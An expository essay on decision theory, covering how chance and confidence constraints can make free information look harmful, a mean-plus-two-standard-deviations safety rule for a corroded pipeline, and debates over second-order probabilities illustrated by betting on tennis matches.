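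Good's theorem has other exceptions. It assumes that looking is free, that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that looking doesn't itself affect the outcomes of later actions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible decision theories available for them. For example, an agent might say only that the chance of a good component is between 40% and 60%. The owner of the component has precise beliefs and meets the other assumptions, so the constraint alone makes the theorem fail here.

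### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers encountered this problem in the 1970s with chance constraints, which cap the probability that a plan violates a requirement. For the component, the two kinds of rule are equivalent, because the belief is above 90% exactly when the chance of failure is below 5.9%. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information had a negative value under a chance constraint, and perfect information was worse than a sample.

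An example from climate policy shows how both can happen. *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner who wants the cheapest policy that keeps the chance of exceeding 2°C of warming to at most 50%. The climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C. Policy I stays below the limit only if the sensitivity is 2°C, policy II if it is 2 or 3°C, and policy III in every case. The policies cost 1, 2 and 10 respectively (numbers made up here to fit the example).

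With no further information, the planner picks policy II, which costs 2 and has a one-third chance of exceeding the limit. If the planner learns the true sensitivity before choosing, each policy is certain either to succeed or to fail, and only one that succeeds satisfies the constraint. The planner then pays 1, 2 or 10 depending on the sensitivity, an average of 4.33, so perfect information has a value of −2.33.

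A study that reveals only whether the sensitivity is 4 does slightly less damage than perfect information. If the sensitivity is 4, the planner's cost is 10. If not, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and policy I meets the 50% limit at a cost of 1. The average cost is 4, which is 2 more than without the study, so the study's value is −2. In Blau's example too, partial and perfect information both have negative value, and perfect information is worse. The sign depends on what the study reveals, however. A study that revealed only whether the sensitivity was 2 would lower the average cost to 1.67.

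Schmidt and colleagues explain the negative values by noting that new information changes which policies are permitted, and that the objective counts the cost of meeting the target but none of the benefit. The planner's extra spending can therefore bring safety that the objective doesn't record. Perfect information, for example, reduces the chance of exceeding the limit from one third to zero. But the study that reveals only whether the sensitivity is 4 doubles the average cost without reducing the overall risk. After that study, the planner is safe if the sensitivity is 4 but exceeds the limit if it is 3, so the risk is still one third.

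New information can also leave the planner with no permitted policy. If even policy III failed at a sensitivity of 4, policy II would still satisfy the 50% limit before the planner learned anything, but no policy would satisfy it once the planner knew that the sensitivity was 4. The component's owner does not have this problem because it can always leave the component alone.

### The replies to Blau

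Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, rejected the criticism in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They treated the negative values and the odd ranking of perfect and sample information as separate issues, and complained that Blau had drawn philosophical objections from the example without developing them.

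Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, broadened the criticism by comparing chance constraints with recourse models, in which a planner who misses a requirement can take corrective action afterwards at a cost. Recourse models need a price for the shortfall, whereas a chance constraint only limits how often one occurs. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique." Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that their critics had contrived a very simple example to condemn the whole method and had analysed it wrongly.

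A more productive exchange began with Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), which derived the value of a sample for both kinds of model. According to Schmidt and colleagues, Jagannathan let the planner trade cost against the probability of a violation so that this value would not go negative. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this was no longer the same problem. The value of information isn't negative in Jagannathan's version because that version maximizes a utility function, so it doesn't refute Blau's example.

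LaValle had already given a general reason in *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986). LaValle proved that some chance-constrained problems have no utility function whose maximization gives the same solutions at every level of the constraint, although people had hoped to find one for each problem. For problems with finitely many actions, no such function exists if the best unconstrained plan can miss one of the goals that the constraints protect. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample to LaValle's further claim that the utility function in the 1985 paper had to be linear. In the same issue of *Management Science*, Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

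LaValle was right on the point that matters for the component. Jagannathan's planner resembles the agent that prices a failure at \$15.9 million, which would take the free test, but the constrained agent would still decline it. Schmidt and colleagues also side with LaValle and report that they could find no convincing non-linear trade-off equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

They trace the problem to a violation of the independence axiom, one of the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed to be necessary for expected utility. Suppose the chance of failure is capped at 5.9%. Plan A fails 5% of the time and plan B fails 1% of the time but earns less, so the agent prefers A. Now let a coin toss decide whether the agent gets its chosen plan or a third plan that fails 10% of the time. The overall chance of failure is then 7.5% if the agent chooses A, which exceeds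 the cap, and 5.5% if it chooses B. The agent therefore switches to B, although the coin and the third plan are the same whichever it chooses. The independence axiom rules out such a switch. Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that information can harm any agent that violates the axiom, correctly foresees its own later decisions, and ignores options it has already passed up.

Finance offers a separate objection. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers investors who maximize expected wealth subject to a cap on the probability of ruin. One example has three candidate portfolios:

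| Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.89 |
| 55% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 1.12 |

An investor with a cap of 60% chooses the middle portfolio, but no fixed price on ruin would lead to that choice. Moving from the top portfolio to the middle one gains 0.08 for 20 points of added risk, and moving on to the bottom one gains another 0.15 for another 20 points. Anyone who finds the first move worthwhile should also make the second. Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility theory shouldn't fix the cap in advance. The consistent alternative is to put a price on ruin, using a utility function equal to wealth, minus a fixed deduction whenever wealth falls below the level needed for survival.

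### When a limit still makes sense

These arguments count against a constraint only if someone can put a price on violating it, and climate economists disagree about whether anyone can. Schmidt and colleagues cite critics of cost-benefit analysis who think that combining lost lives, lost species and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet in a single monetary damage function hides ethical dilemmas instead of resolving them. As a compromise, Schmidt and colleagues propose minimizing a weighted sum of the cost and the probability of exceeding the target. This restores the value of information, but they admit that decision makers would find the weight hard to choose.

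Much of such a weight is still guesswork. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz priced climate damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health, and kept a separate penalty for the remaining risks. The priced damage accounted for 58% of the risk captured by a 2°C target that the world must meet with 65% probability. The other 42% covers harm that nobody has yet quantified, unless the target is too strict. A planner who dropped the target and counted only the priced damage would ignore that 42%.

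A threshold still puts an implicit price on failure, and that price varies with the reward. If a successful use earned \$100,000 instead of \$1 million, a threshold of 0.9 would imply a failure cost of \$1.6 million. If it earned \$10 million, the implied cost would be \$159 million. This is a strange way to value an injury to a bystander, because the injury is equally bad whatever the reward.

A fixed price also has an awkward consequence, because a large enough reward can justify any risk. If a successful use earned \$20 million and a failure cost \$15.9 million, the agent would use a component that it knew to be bad, even though half of those uses would fail. People who object to this usually think that some risks to others are unacceptable whatever the reward, and a constraint expresses that view better than any price.

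The case for a limit is strongest when the person who sets it isn't the one who takes the risk. Suppose that a failure costs the owner \$1 million and the neighbours another \$14.9 million. A regulator could charge the owner \$14.9 million for each failure, and the owner would then weigh the whole harm. But an owner with only \$2 million can't lose more than that, so it would act as if a failure cost \$2 million and use the component at any belief above 34%. Compensation also comes too late for anyone who has died. A threshold applies before the failure, and a regulator can check it against the test record without knowing what the owner earns or owns. The heating-oil planners for whom Charnes and colleagues wrote their constraints were in a similar position, because the commitment to meet demand was company policy and they couldn't trade it away.

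This arrangement also makes the aversion to evidence more dangerous. An owner who has passed four tests and meets the regulator's threshold gains \$9,200 by refusing the fifth. Counting the neighbours' losses too, the refusal costs \$220,000. The regulator would see only that the component had passed every test it was given. To prevent this, the regulator could decide which tests the owner must run and require the owner to report every result.

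It could also combine the threshold with a charge, which wouldn't have to cover the full harm. Once a failure costs the owner more than \$1.6 million, the owner no longer wants to use a component that has failed its fifth test, so the owner loses nothing by learning the result. Even the owner with \$2 million would then accept the free test.

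## A corroded pipeline and the limit on mean plus two standard deviations

The component is either good or bad, so its owner has only one belief to keep track of, but most real equipment is more complicated. Agrell and colleagues studied a more realistic case, an offshore pipeline with a patch of corrosion. Its operator has to find out whether the pipeline is safe enough to keep running. They replaced the confidence threshold with a limit on the mean plus two standard deviations of the failure probability.

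### When the pipe bursts

A pipe bursts when the pressure inside it exceeds what the corroded wall can hold, which happens when

$$g = X_m \, p_{FE} - p_d$$

falls below zero. Here $p_d$ is the pressure and $p_{FE}$ is the pipe's capacity according to a finite element simulation, which divides the wall into small pieces and computes the stress in each. Simulations are imperfect, so the model multiplies this capacity by an error factor $X_m$, the ratio of the true capacity to the simulated one.

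The corroded pipe in Agrell and Dahl's example is 800 mm across, with a wall about 20 mm thick and a defect about 200 mm long. The pressure averages 15.75 megapascals, roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure. The wall thickness, the strength of the steel and the pressure vary by chance, so their uncertainty is aleatory. The epistemic uncertainty is about the depth of the defect, the average of the error factor, and the simulated capacity, which is uncertain because each simulation covers only one combination of inputs. The operator can reduce these three uncertainties by, respectively, inspecting the defect, doing a laboratory test and running another simulation.

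To avoid running real simulations in their example, Agrell and Dahl used a simplified capacity formula from the engineering guidelines:

$$p_{FE} = 1.05 \cdot \frac{2ts}{D-t} \cdot \frac{1 - d/t}{1 - (d/t)/Q}, \qquad Q = \sqrt{1 + 0.31\,\frac{l^2}{Dt}}.$$

The wall has thickness $t$ and strength $s$, the pipe has diameter $D$, and the defect has depth $d$ and length $l$. The last fraction accounts for the corrosion and equals one for an undamaged wall, dropping to zero when the defect goes all the way through.

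If the simulations are right on average, these inputs give roughly the following failure probabilities:

| Depth of the defect, as a share of the wall | Typical capacity (megapascals) | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.5 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 23.5 | 0.2% |
| 65% | 20.1 | 4% |
| 80% | 14.7 | 70% |

The operator wants the failure probability below 0.001, which requires a depth below about 45%. In Agrell and Dahl's example the true depth is 30%, so the pipe meets this requirement. But the operator starts with a best guess of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so every depth in the table is plausible.

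### Why the rule uses a mean and a spread

A confidence constraint for this pipe might require 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. For the component, one line of Bayes' rule gives the required posterior. The pipeline is harder because no single state counts as "safe enough". A defect 30% deep qualifies if the simulations are right on average, but if the true capacity averages 10% less than simulated, the same defect gives a failure probability of about 0.3%, three times the limit. The operator would have to work out the failure probability for every combination of depth, model error and simulated capacity, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that meet the limit.

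Every step of that is slow. Agrell and Dahl estimate that plain random simulation takes around 100,000 draws to find a failure probability of 0.001 to within about 10%. The operator would need many such simulations to estimate the distribution of the failure probability, and would have to repeat the process for each possible result of each experiment under consideration.

Agrell and Dahl use a shortcut called the unscented transform, which replaces the distribution of the unknown quantities with a few weighted points that have the same mean and spread. The program calculates the failure probability at each point, then takes the weighted mean and standard deviation of those probabilities. They use $2n+1$ points for $n$ unknown quantities, so three unknowns need seven. Seven points can give a usable mean and standard deviation, but little information about how much of the failure probability's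 distribution lies above 0.001.

The shortcut is also crude in assuming that if the estimate of the simulated capacity is too high for one set of inputs, it is too high for all of them. Agrell and Dahl noticed that the transform tends to overstate the variance. Under a limit on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, this error is on the safe side because it makes a pipe harder to clear. They use the shortcut only to choose experiments, then check the remaining uncertainty with a full simulation.

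### Forty experiments to reach a verdict

In *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, the operator keeps the pipe running if

$$E[p_f] + 2\,\mathrm{Std}(p_f) < 0.001$$

and intervenes if

$$E[p_f] - 2\,\mathrm{Std}(p_f) > 0.001.$$

The operator keeps ordering experiments until one of these holds. Measuring the defect costs 10, a laboratory test costs 1 and a computer run costs 0.1. The operator can run at most 40 experiments and has to choose them well, because 40 computer runs cost less than half as much as one measurement but may not provide enough information to decide.

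Agrell and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for choosing the experiments, then tested it in 100 simulated runs. It reached a verdict in 94% of them, compared with about 60% each for a policy that chose experiments at random and one that went through them in a fixed order. With 100 runs, the gap is far too large to be luck. But a verdict only means that the calculated bounds cleared the limit, so the 94% doesn't measure how often the policy's verdicts were right.

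Earlier work by Agrell and Dahl shows why the order of experiments matters. Their planner looked only one experiment ahead, and the three kinds of experiment cost nearly the same. Under a stricter rule that used four standard deviations instead of two, it needed an average of two depth measurements, ten laboratory tests and 23 computer runs to reach a verdict. No verdict was possible without at least one depth measurement. Agrell and Dahl warn that if a measurement cost too much, the planner would never order one and would keep ordering tests and computer runs forever. In the later paper, a measurement costs a hundred times as much as a computer run, so a planner has to look far enough ahead to account for the measurement it will eventually need. At those prices, the earlier planner's experiments would have cost an average of 32.3, including 20 for the two measurements.

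One precise inspection, with an error of 2% of the wall thickness, cuts the standard deviation of the corrosion depth from 15 percentage points to 2. Laboratory tests reduce uncertainty more slowly. It takes ten tests to cut the standard deviation of the average error factor from 10% to 3%, because the ratio of true to simulated capacity varies from test to test.

The operator also needs a plan for pipes that remain undecided after 40 experiments. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pipe's failure probability is one half and an 80% chance that it is zero. The mean is 10%, a hundred times the limit, but the standard deviation is 20%, so the mean minus two standard deviations is below zero and the rule doesn't require intervention. If the operator keeps such a pipe running while it is undecided, the rule offers very little protection. Under a confidence constraint, the operator would have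 to shut the pipe down until the evidence was good enough.

### What two standard deviations guarantee

Even the mean alone limits how probable high values can be. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, explain this with play-dough on a seesaw that runs from 0 to 1 and has to balance at a point $m$. The share of dough at or beyond a point $a$ to the right of $m$ is largest when that dough sits exactly at $a$, where it has the least leverage, and the rest sits at 0. That share is $m/a$. With probability in place of dough, this is Markov's inequality. If a pipe's mean failure probability is 0.0002, the chance that its failure probability is 0.001 or more is at most 20%.

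Cantelli's inequality, which adds the standard deviation, follows from the same idea. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the failure probability and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. For any positive number $\lambda$, Markov's inequality for squared quantities gives

$$P(p_f - \mu \ge k\sigma) \;\le\; P\big((p_f - \mu + \lambda)^2 \ge (k\sigma + \lambda)^2\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}{(k\sigma + \lambda)^2}.$$

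The right side is smallest when $\lambda = \sigma/k$, which gives

$$P(p_f \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

For $k = 2$ the bound is one fifth. An operator who keeps the pipe running under the rule can therefore be at least 80% confident that its failure probability is below 0.001, whatever the shape of the distribution. An operator who intervenes under the rule can likewise be at least 80% confident that the failure probability is above that limit. The operator would need $k = 3$ for 90% confidence and about 4.36 for 95%. The four standard deviations in Agrell and Dahl's earlier rule guarantee at least 94% confidence.

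These figures can't be improved without knowing more about the distribution. Suppose there is a 19% chance that a pipe's failure probability is exactly 0.001 and an 81% chance that it is zero. The mean plus two standard deviations is 0.000975, so the pipe passes even though we are only 81% confident that it meets the limit.

Knowing something about the shape of the distribution helps a lot:

| Distribution of the failure probability | Confidence when $k = 2$ | $k$ needed for 95% |
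|---|---|---|
| Any | at least 80% | 4.36 |
| Any with a single peak | at least 91.1% | 2.81 |
| Normal | 97.7% | 1.64 |

Relying on the last row for the pipeline would be rash, because it assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetric. The pipe's failure probability rises from 0.2% to 4% and then to 70% as the defect gets deeper, so its distribution has a long upper tail. This doesn't necessarily make the confidence much lower. If the logarithm of the failure probability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean plus two standard deviations gives 96.3% confidence. The true figure for a given pipe is probably well above 80%, but an operator who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't count on that.

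*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) uses a similar margin for problems such as choosing a drug dose, where a larger dose makes side effects both worse on average and less predictable. Many existing methods limit only the expected harm. This paper's method adds a multiple of the noise scale to the expected harm and requires the total to stay below the limit. It assumes that the tails of the noise are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, so 95% confidence requires a multiple of only 2.45, compared with 4.36 under Cantelli's inequality. The margin covers aleatory uncertainty, the random variation in a patient's response, while a separate confidence level covers epistemic uncertainty about the average response. In the paper's experiments, the method exceeded the limit much less often than methods that restrict only expected harm.

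Any pipe that passes the pipeline rule also has an overall chance of failure (the mean) below 0.001, so it would also satisfy a chance constraint with the same limit.

Both guarantees depend on the operator's mean and standard deviation being right. Agrell and Dahl guard against some mistakes by starting from pessimistic assumptions. They estimate the simulated capacity with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every input, with the standard deviation shrinking near inputs already simulated. Far from any simulation, the estimate falls back to −10 megapascals, as if the pipe would burst under no pressure at all, so the operator has to run simulations before the pipe can pass.

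*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (Jin and Sun, 2025) also sorts systems into safe, unsafe and undecided, but with strict bounds. The method starts from facts about the inputs, such as ranges and averages, and computes the highest and lowest failure probabilities consistent with them. A system is certified as safe if even the highest probability is within the limit. More facts can only narrow the range, so a certified system stays certified unless one of the original facts was wrong. Unlike the component's owner in the previous section, an operator under this rule would have no reason to avoid a free test. But the facts have to be certain, and one depth measurement with normally distributed errors doesn't strictly rule out any depth.

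### Limits for the component

The same rule works for the component that fails in either 1% or 50% of its uses. Starting from even odds, each success lowers both the mean and the standard deviation:

| Successes in a row | Belief that it is good | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 0.066 | 0.156 | 0.378 |
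| 4 | 93.9% | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.275 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.076 |

A limit of 0.3 requires four successes, as does the confidence threshold of 0.9. Cantelli's inequality guarantees only 80% confidence at that point, but the owner can calculate the exact figure, 93.9%, because there are only two possible failure rates.

For a component that should fail only once in a hundred uses, a limit of 0.1 requires eight successes and is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 99.2%. In the ten-day game, that would leave only two days for using the component and reduce the expected reward from \$3.47 million to \$0.85 million. Anyone who sets such a limit should therefore work out how much evidence it requires, because this is hard to judge from the number alone.

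### A component that qualifies by failing

With a limit of 0.6, the rule gives absurd results. A component that the owner knows to be bad has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of zero, so it scores 0.5 and passes. An untested component can't be worse than the bad one and may be much better, yet it scores 0.745 and fails.

The owner could get permission to use the untested component by testing it. Two successes in a row would be enough, lowering its score to 0.504. Two failures in a row would also be enough. The owner would then be 99.96% sure that the component was bad, so the standard deviation would almost vanish and the score would drop to 0.519. If the component then worked five times in a row, the owner would have to stop using it, because the successes would raise the probability that it was good just enough to push the score back over the limit.

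This happens because the standard deviation measures spread in both directions. A chance that the component is better than expected widens the distribution, and under the rule a wider distribution counts against the component.

Nobody would set a limit of 0.6 for a component like this, and with any limit below 0.5 a bad component can't qualify. But the flaw also appears in the pipeline at the real limit of 0.001. Suppose one pipe has a failure probability of exactly 0.0009, and another is equally likely to have one of 0.0001 or 0.0009. The first pipe passes. The second has a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0004, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 0.0013 and it fails the test, although the operator is certain it meets the limit. The operator would have to pay for more experiments on it or use the first pipe instead. Even someone who thinks uncertainty should count against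 an action (a view the next section examines) would have no reason to prefer the first pipe.

The flaw wastes money on unnecessary experiments and sometimes steers the operator towards the worse of two acceptable options. It can't let through a pipe whose overall chance of failure is above the limit, because the mean alone would then exceed the limit.

### Percentile limits

A limit on an upper percentile avoids this problem. If the 95th percentile of the failure probability must be below 0.001, both of these pipes pass, since neither can have a failure probability above 0.0009. More generally, if one pipe is at least as safe as another in every possible case, its 95th percentile can't be higher than the other's. For the component, a limit of 0.6 on the 95th percentile would let the owner use any component, even a bad one. A limit of 0.3 would exclude the bad one and allow the untested one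 after five successes, when the owner is more than 95% confident that it is good.

The main attraction of the mean-plus-spread rule is that a mean and standard deviation are easier to calculate than a percentile. A percentile also doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a pipe's failure probability is 0.0001 and a 4% chance that it is one half. The 95th percentile is 0.0001, so the pipe passes easily, even though its overall chance of failure is 2%, twenty times the limit. Under the mean-plus-spread rule, the pipe scores 0.216 and fails.

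The limit on mean plus two standard deviations is very sensitive to unlikely disasters. If a pipe is either perfectly safe or certain to burst, it passes only if the chance of the latter is below about one in four million. Under the percentile limit, that chance can be almost one in twenty.

An operator could close this gap by limiting the mean as well as the percentile. The pipe with a failure probability of 0.0009 and the more uncertain pipe compared with it would both still pass, but the pipe with a 4% chance of having a failure probability of 0.5 would not. The operator could instead limit the average failure probability over the worst 5% of the distribution, which would be 0.4 for that pipe. Agrell and Dahl suggest a related idea for future work, the buffered failure probability, an alternative to the ordinary failure probability that accounts for the tail of a structure's performance.

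### Choosing which settings are safe to try

Engineers who tune machines by trial and error use the same kind of bound to decide which settings they may try. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for cases where every trial has to perform above a safety threshold, and reports tests on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. A Gaussian process estimates how well each setting will perform, and the user may try only settings whose estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation is above the threshold. The pipeline operator can inspect the pipe without raising the pressure, but a SafeOpt user learns only by running the machine, so the method needs at least one setting that is safe from the start. Each trial uses the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or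 might show that further settings are safe, as *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the bounds to more general kinds of measurement noise, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that the settings tried in each round are safe with high probability, again given a safe start. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), common shortcuts used in practice often invalidate the theoretical guarantees, though they may still make the search usefully cautious, and researchers have reported safety violations when the Gaussian process itself was misconfigured.

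## Three tennis matches and the weight of evidence

The mean-plus-spread rule counts uncertainty about a failure probability against an action, even when the overall chance of failure stays the same. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988) give a well-known argument for doing so in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, first published in 1982. They imagine that a Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in match A thoroughly, including their past results and present form, and expects a very even contest. She has never heard of the players in match B. All she knows about match C is that one player is excellent and the other is an amateur, so that everyone else considers the result a foregone conclusion. She doesn't know which player is which.

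If pressed, Julie would give every player in the three matches a 50% chance of winning. An agent that simply maximizes expected utility would therefore treat the three bets alike. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think she could rationally bet on match A and decline the other two.

The obvious difference between matches A and B is how much evidence supports the 50%. John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of the evidence in 1921. If an unfamiliar coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at one half, but the evidence for that figure has far more weight. Julie knows more about match C than about match B, including that neither player's real chance of winning is anywhere near 50%.

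### Assuming the worst of the reliable probabilities

Under the theory, Julie first considers every probability distribution that her information doesn't rule out, ranks them by how well the evidence supports them, and keeps those that are reliable enough. She then calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution she kept, and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

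Suppose a bet on a player wins 110 units of utility or loses 100. If the player wins with probability $p$, the bet is worth

$$110p - 100(1-p) = 210p - 100,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 47.6%. For match A, Julie might keep only the chances between 48% and 52%. The bet is then worth at least 0.8, so she takes it. For match C, suppose the excellent player wins 95% of the time. Julie has to keep two distributions, because her evidence supports them equally. The bet is worth 99.5 if she has backed the excellent player and −89.5 if she has backed the amateur. Declining is worth zero, so she declines, and backing the other player would have the same worst case. Her choice in match B depends on her cutoff. If she keeps only chances close to 50% she bets, and if she also keeps lopsided ones she doesn't.

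In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Weirich points out that the theory treats two risks differently. Julie decides for herself how much to risk throwing out the correct distribution. But the theory then requires everyone to judge an act by its worst remaining case, however willing they are to risk money.

The first step works much like a confidence constraint. According to Weirich, Gärdenfors and Sahlin encourage readers to think of a distribution's reliability as the likelihood that it is the correct one. In the component example, a success gains 10 and a failure loses 20. Using a bad component loses 5 on average, so the owner won't use the component while "bad" is still on the list of hypotheses. If the owner crosses off any hypothesis whose posterior falls below 10%, four straight successes are enough to allow its use, just as they are under a confidence threshold of 0.9.

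After that the two rules differ. The owner who has ruled out "bad" values a use at 9.7, as if the component were certainly good. An owner who maximizes expected reward under a confidence constraint still counts the 6.1% chance that it is bad, and so values a use at 8.8. If each use required a licence costing 9, the first owner would buy one and the second wouldn't. So a theory designed for caution can make an owner too bold once it has led them to rule out a possibility.

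### The strict Bayesian reply

For a single bet, a strict Bayesian will answer that only the mean probability matters. If Julie gives weight $w_i$ to the possibility that her player's chance is $p_i$, the bet is worth

$$\sum_i w_i(210p_i - 100) = 210\,\bar{p} - 100, \qquad \bar{p} = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

The spread of the $p_i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. In match C the calculation is 0.5 × 99.5 + 0.5 × (−89.5) = 5, the same as for an even match.

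Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, accepts that an agent that has probabilities over probabilities and averages at both levels makes the same choices as one that has only the averaged probability. Some economists avoid this result by applying a curved function to the expected utilities before averaging them, which penalizes spread. Critics compare this to not seeing that a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is a 10% chance of the prize. Hill reports the economist Massimo Marinacci's reply that physical randomness and ignorance of the underlying mechanism are different sources of uncertainty, and that a person may reasonably have different attitudes towards them.

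Howard Raiffa used a coin toss in 1961 to argue against this kind of caution. Suppose Julie tosses a coin to decide which player in match C to back. Her chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whichever player is the excellent one. The plan is worth 5 under both distributions, so Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule recommends it. But once the coin has landed, she has a bet on a particular player, with a worst case of −89.5. The rule then requires her to withdraw, even though the toss gave her no new information about the players.

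Weirich respects Julie's caution within expected utility theory by letting an outcome include the risk she ran as well as the money she won or lost. If she subtracts more than 5 units for her dislike of betting on so little evidence, the bet on match C has a negative expected utility and she declines it. This makes her choices consistent. But if she may subtract any amount for the risk, the theory can accommodate almost any choice and gives her little guidance about how much caution is sensible.

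### The person offering the bet

Julie may also have an ordinary reason to refuse the bet on match C, because everyone else knows who will win. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the bookmaker has deliberately offered her a bet on the amateur, and that otherwise her player is equally likely to be the amateur or the stronger player. Her chance of winning is then 0.06 × 5% + 0.94 × 50% = 47.3%, just below the break-even figure, so even a strict Bayesian would decline. This reason is much weaker in match A, where the bookmaker can't know much more than she does.

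In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen argues that this sort of suspicion explains the results of an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. In versions of it, people can bet on an urn with a known mix of colours or one with an unknown mix, and most prefer the known mix. But the experimenter usually knows what is in the other urn, or people may suspect so. When Chen had other participants generate the unknown mix, which removed the experimenter's advantage, the preference reversed. Other attempts to remove that advantage have had mixed results. Chen cites one in which balls fell through an irregular board of nails to determine the mix, and most people still avoided the unknown urn.

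The explanation matters for a component when a seller chooses which one to offer. A buyer who thinks half of all components are good should be less confident in one that an informed seller is eager to get rid of. That is a reason to lower the mean of the buyer's estimate, but it doesn't require a separate penalty for the estimate's spread.

### How people bet

Gärdenfors and Sahlin also cite experiments by Sahlin and Robert Goldsmith. People estimated the probabilities of various events and rated how reliable each estimate was. They then ranked lottery tickets that would pay out if the events happened. Except at fairly low probabilities, they tended to prefer tickets whose estimates they had rated more reliable. *The role of second-order probabilities in decision making* (Sahlin and Goldsmith, 1983) summarizes two studies of three types of bet. The results supported the idea that most people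 followed one of two models of how uncertainty about probabilities affects choice.

Later evidence is less favourable. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence in each answer. People could then bet either on their answer or on a lottery whose stated chance of winning equalled that confidence. They chose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65%, but above that they preferred to bet on their own answers. A dislike of vague probabilities alone would have led them to choose the lottery every time. Heath and Tversky conclude that people like to bet where they feel knowledgeable, partly because they can then take credit for winning and avoid some of the blame for losing. In experiments on Ellsberg's bets, Voorhoeve and co-authors found that treating unknown colours as equally likely predicted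 people's choices substantially better than worst-case rules did.

None of this settles what Julie should do, because feeling knowledgeable is a poor substitute for weighty evidence. The paid participants in Heath and Tversky's study were right 47% of the time but 60% confident on average, so betting on their own answers was, on average, worse than taking the matched lottery.

### What spread changes

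A test is more useful when the possible probabilities are widely spread. If a friend told Julie who the excellent player in match C was, she could back that player, and her bet would be worth 99.5 instead of 5. In match A, she has hardly anything left to learn. So if she can ask before betting, match C is more attractive than match A because of its uncertainty. Similarly, a free trial adds value to an untested component but not to one already known to fail in 25.5% of its uses.

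Spread also makes failures cluster. Suppose the owner uses the same component ten times, regardless of any failures. The second column below gives the chances for an untested component, and the third gives the chances if each use fails independently with probability 25.5%.

| | Untested component | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| No failures | 45.3% | 5.3% |
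| At least one failure | 54.7% | 94.7% |
| Five or more failures | 31.2% | 8.4% |

An untested component is much more likely to get through all ten uses than it would be if failures were independent, because half of all components are good. If it does fail, it probably fails repeatedly. Components that fail at least once fail 4.7 times on average, compared with 2.7 for independent failures.

For $n$ uses of a component whose failure probability has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the number of failures is

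$$n\,m(1-m) + n(n-1)\,\sigma^2.$$

The second term is the effect of spread. It is zero for a single use, which is the strict Bayesian's point, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of uses. For ten uses of the untested component, it is 5.4, compared with 1.9 for the first term.

Whether clustering is bad depends on how the harm adds up. If a single failure would close the factory, the owner should prefer the untested component, which is far less likely to fail even once. If the factory can repair four failures but a fifth would ruin it, the owner should prefer the component whose failures are independent. The same numbers apply to ten machines built to one design that is either good or bad, but their failures may all come at once, before anyone can learn from the first.

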